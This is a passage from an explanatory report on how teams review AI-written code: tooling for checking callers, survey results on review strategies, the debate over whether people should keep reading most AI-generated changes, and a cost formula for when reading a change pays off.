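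The ten calls need a different kind of reading. A tool could list them one under another so that the call with `today` in the wrong position stands out. Named inputs would also help, because the mistake in `refund_due(paid=order.paid, bought_on=today, returned_on=order.date)` is visible without looking at the function. A check inside the function that raises an error when the return date is before the purchase date would catch the swap on the first real order, even if the reviewer missed it.

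When somebody edits a shared function, the review tool could list every caller next to the edit. The reviewer needs that list to judge whether the edit suits them all. Ten callers add about ten lines to read, but if the function has 300 callers, the list is impractical and the reviewer would have to rely on tests and the function's contract.

Someone should first check whether the function already exists. Authors and their tools can do this more easily than reviewers, because they can search the project before opening the pull request. The developers surveyed by Newman and colleagues favoured shifting work from reviewers to authors. Of 14 general strategies, they most often picked expecting authors to review their own changes first (27% put it among the two most helpful), followed by explaining the author's intent (26%) and documenting unwritten knowledge about the code (19%). Only 11% picked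 blocking pull requests above a certain size, but only 18% had seen that done. These rankings show what developers found helpful, and nobody measured whether the strategies led to fewer missed faults.

### Whether people should keep reading most changes

Some engineers think people shouldn't read AI-written code at all. Newman and colleagues quote the company StrongDM's instructions to its agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans." They also cite Martin Monperrus, a researcher who declared the end of code review in 2026, arguing that agents now inspect code better than people do. However, guidelines from the security foundation OWASP and from Debian, which produces a version of Linux, require human review of every pull request on grounds of security and human responsibility.

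One argument for reading less code is that requiring a person to approve every change doesn't make anyone read it. At the company with the doubling target, about a fifth of pull requests received a human comment by April 2026, and half had an approval and no comment. Such approvals may be worse than none, because they make unread code look checked. Even a careful reader misses about half the defects in a few hundred unfamiliar lines. People might prevent more harm by spending the same hours deciding what the software should do, writing tests, and limiting the damage a fault can cause, for example by releasing a change to 1% of customers first. One interviewee expected automated low-level review to allow "much richer higher-level review".

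Supporters of reading most changes reply that nobody can judge a design without knowing the code. One developer didn't want to hand review to an agent because it was "my main mechanism for understanding what's happening in the product." Someone who stops reading the code may judge designs well for a year, while they still remember how the system works, and then get steadily worse. Newman and colleagues also cite a 2026 paper in which Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi warn that "oversight degrades the overseer" and recommend tools that force reviewers to think critically.

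They can also point to faults that only a knowledgeable reader would catch. One interviewee described an AI-written fix that solved the reported problem but would have broken how nearly everyone views their email, which the team noticed only after merging it. Automated reviewers don't yet fill this gap, according to their users. In the survey, 54% said that AI comments missed important issues at least half the time. In the open-source projects that Zhong and colleagues studied, developers adopted 56.5% of the code changes that human reviewers suggested, but only 16.6% of those from AI agents. The review conversations in that study end in November 2025, though, and newer models may do better.

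Much of the disagreement is about how bad a missed fault would be. Leaving aside what the reader learns, reading a change is worth the time if

*p* · *c* · *L* > *t*

where *p* is the chance that the change contains a serious fault, *c* is the chance that the reader catches it, *L* is the time lost if it gets through, and *t* is the time it takes to read. Take a 61-line pull request that needs 17 minutes of reading, with a 5% chance of a fault and a 50% chance of catching it. Reading it pays if a missed fault would cost more than about 11 hours. If good tests and a gradual release keep the cost of a typical fault to two hours, the people who want to read less are right about that change. If a fault could expose customers' payment details, they are wrong.

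The 5% is invented, and better models will lower it, which raises the threshold. If longer changes have proportionally more faults, the threshold stays at 11 hours whatever the length. But the formula gives very different results for shared and single-use code. A fault that takes two hours to deal with in one place is well below the threshold, while the same fault in `refund_due`, which has ten callers, could take 20 hours. A team that has stopped reading most of its code would still have good reason to read that function.
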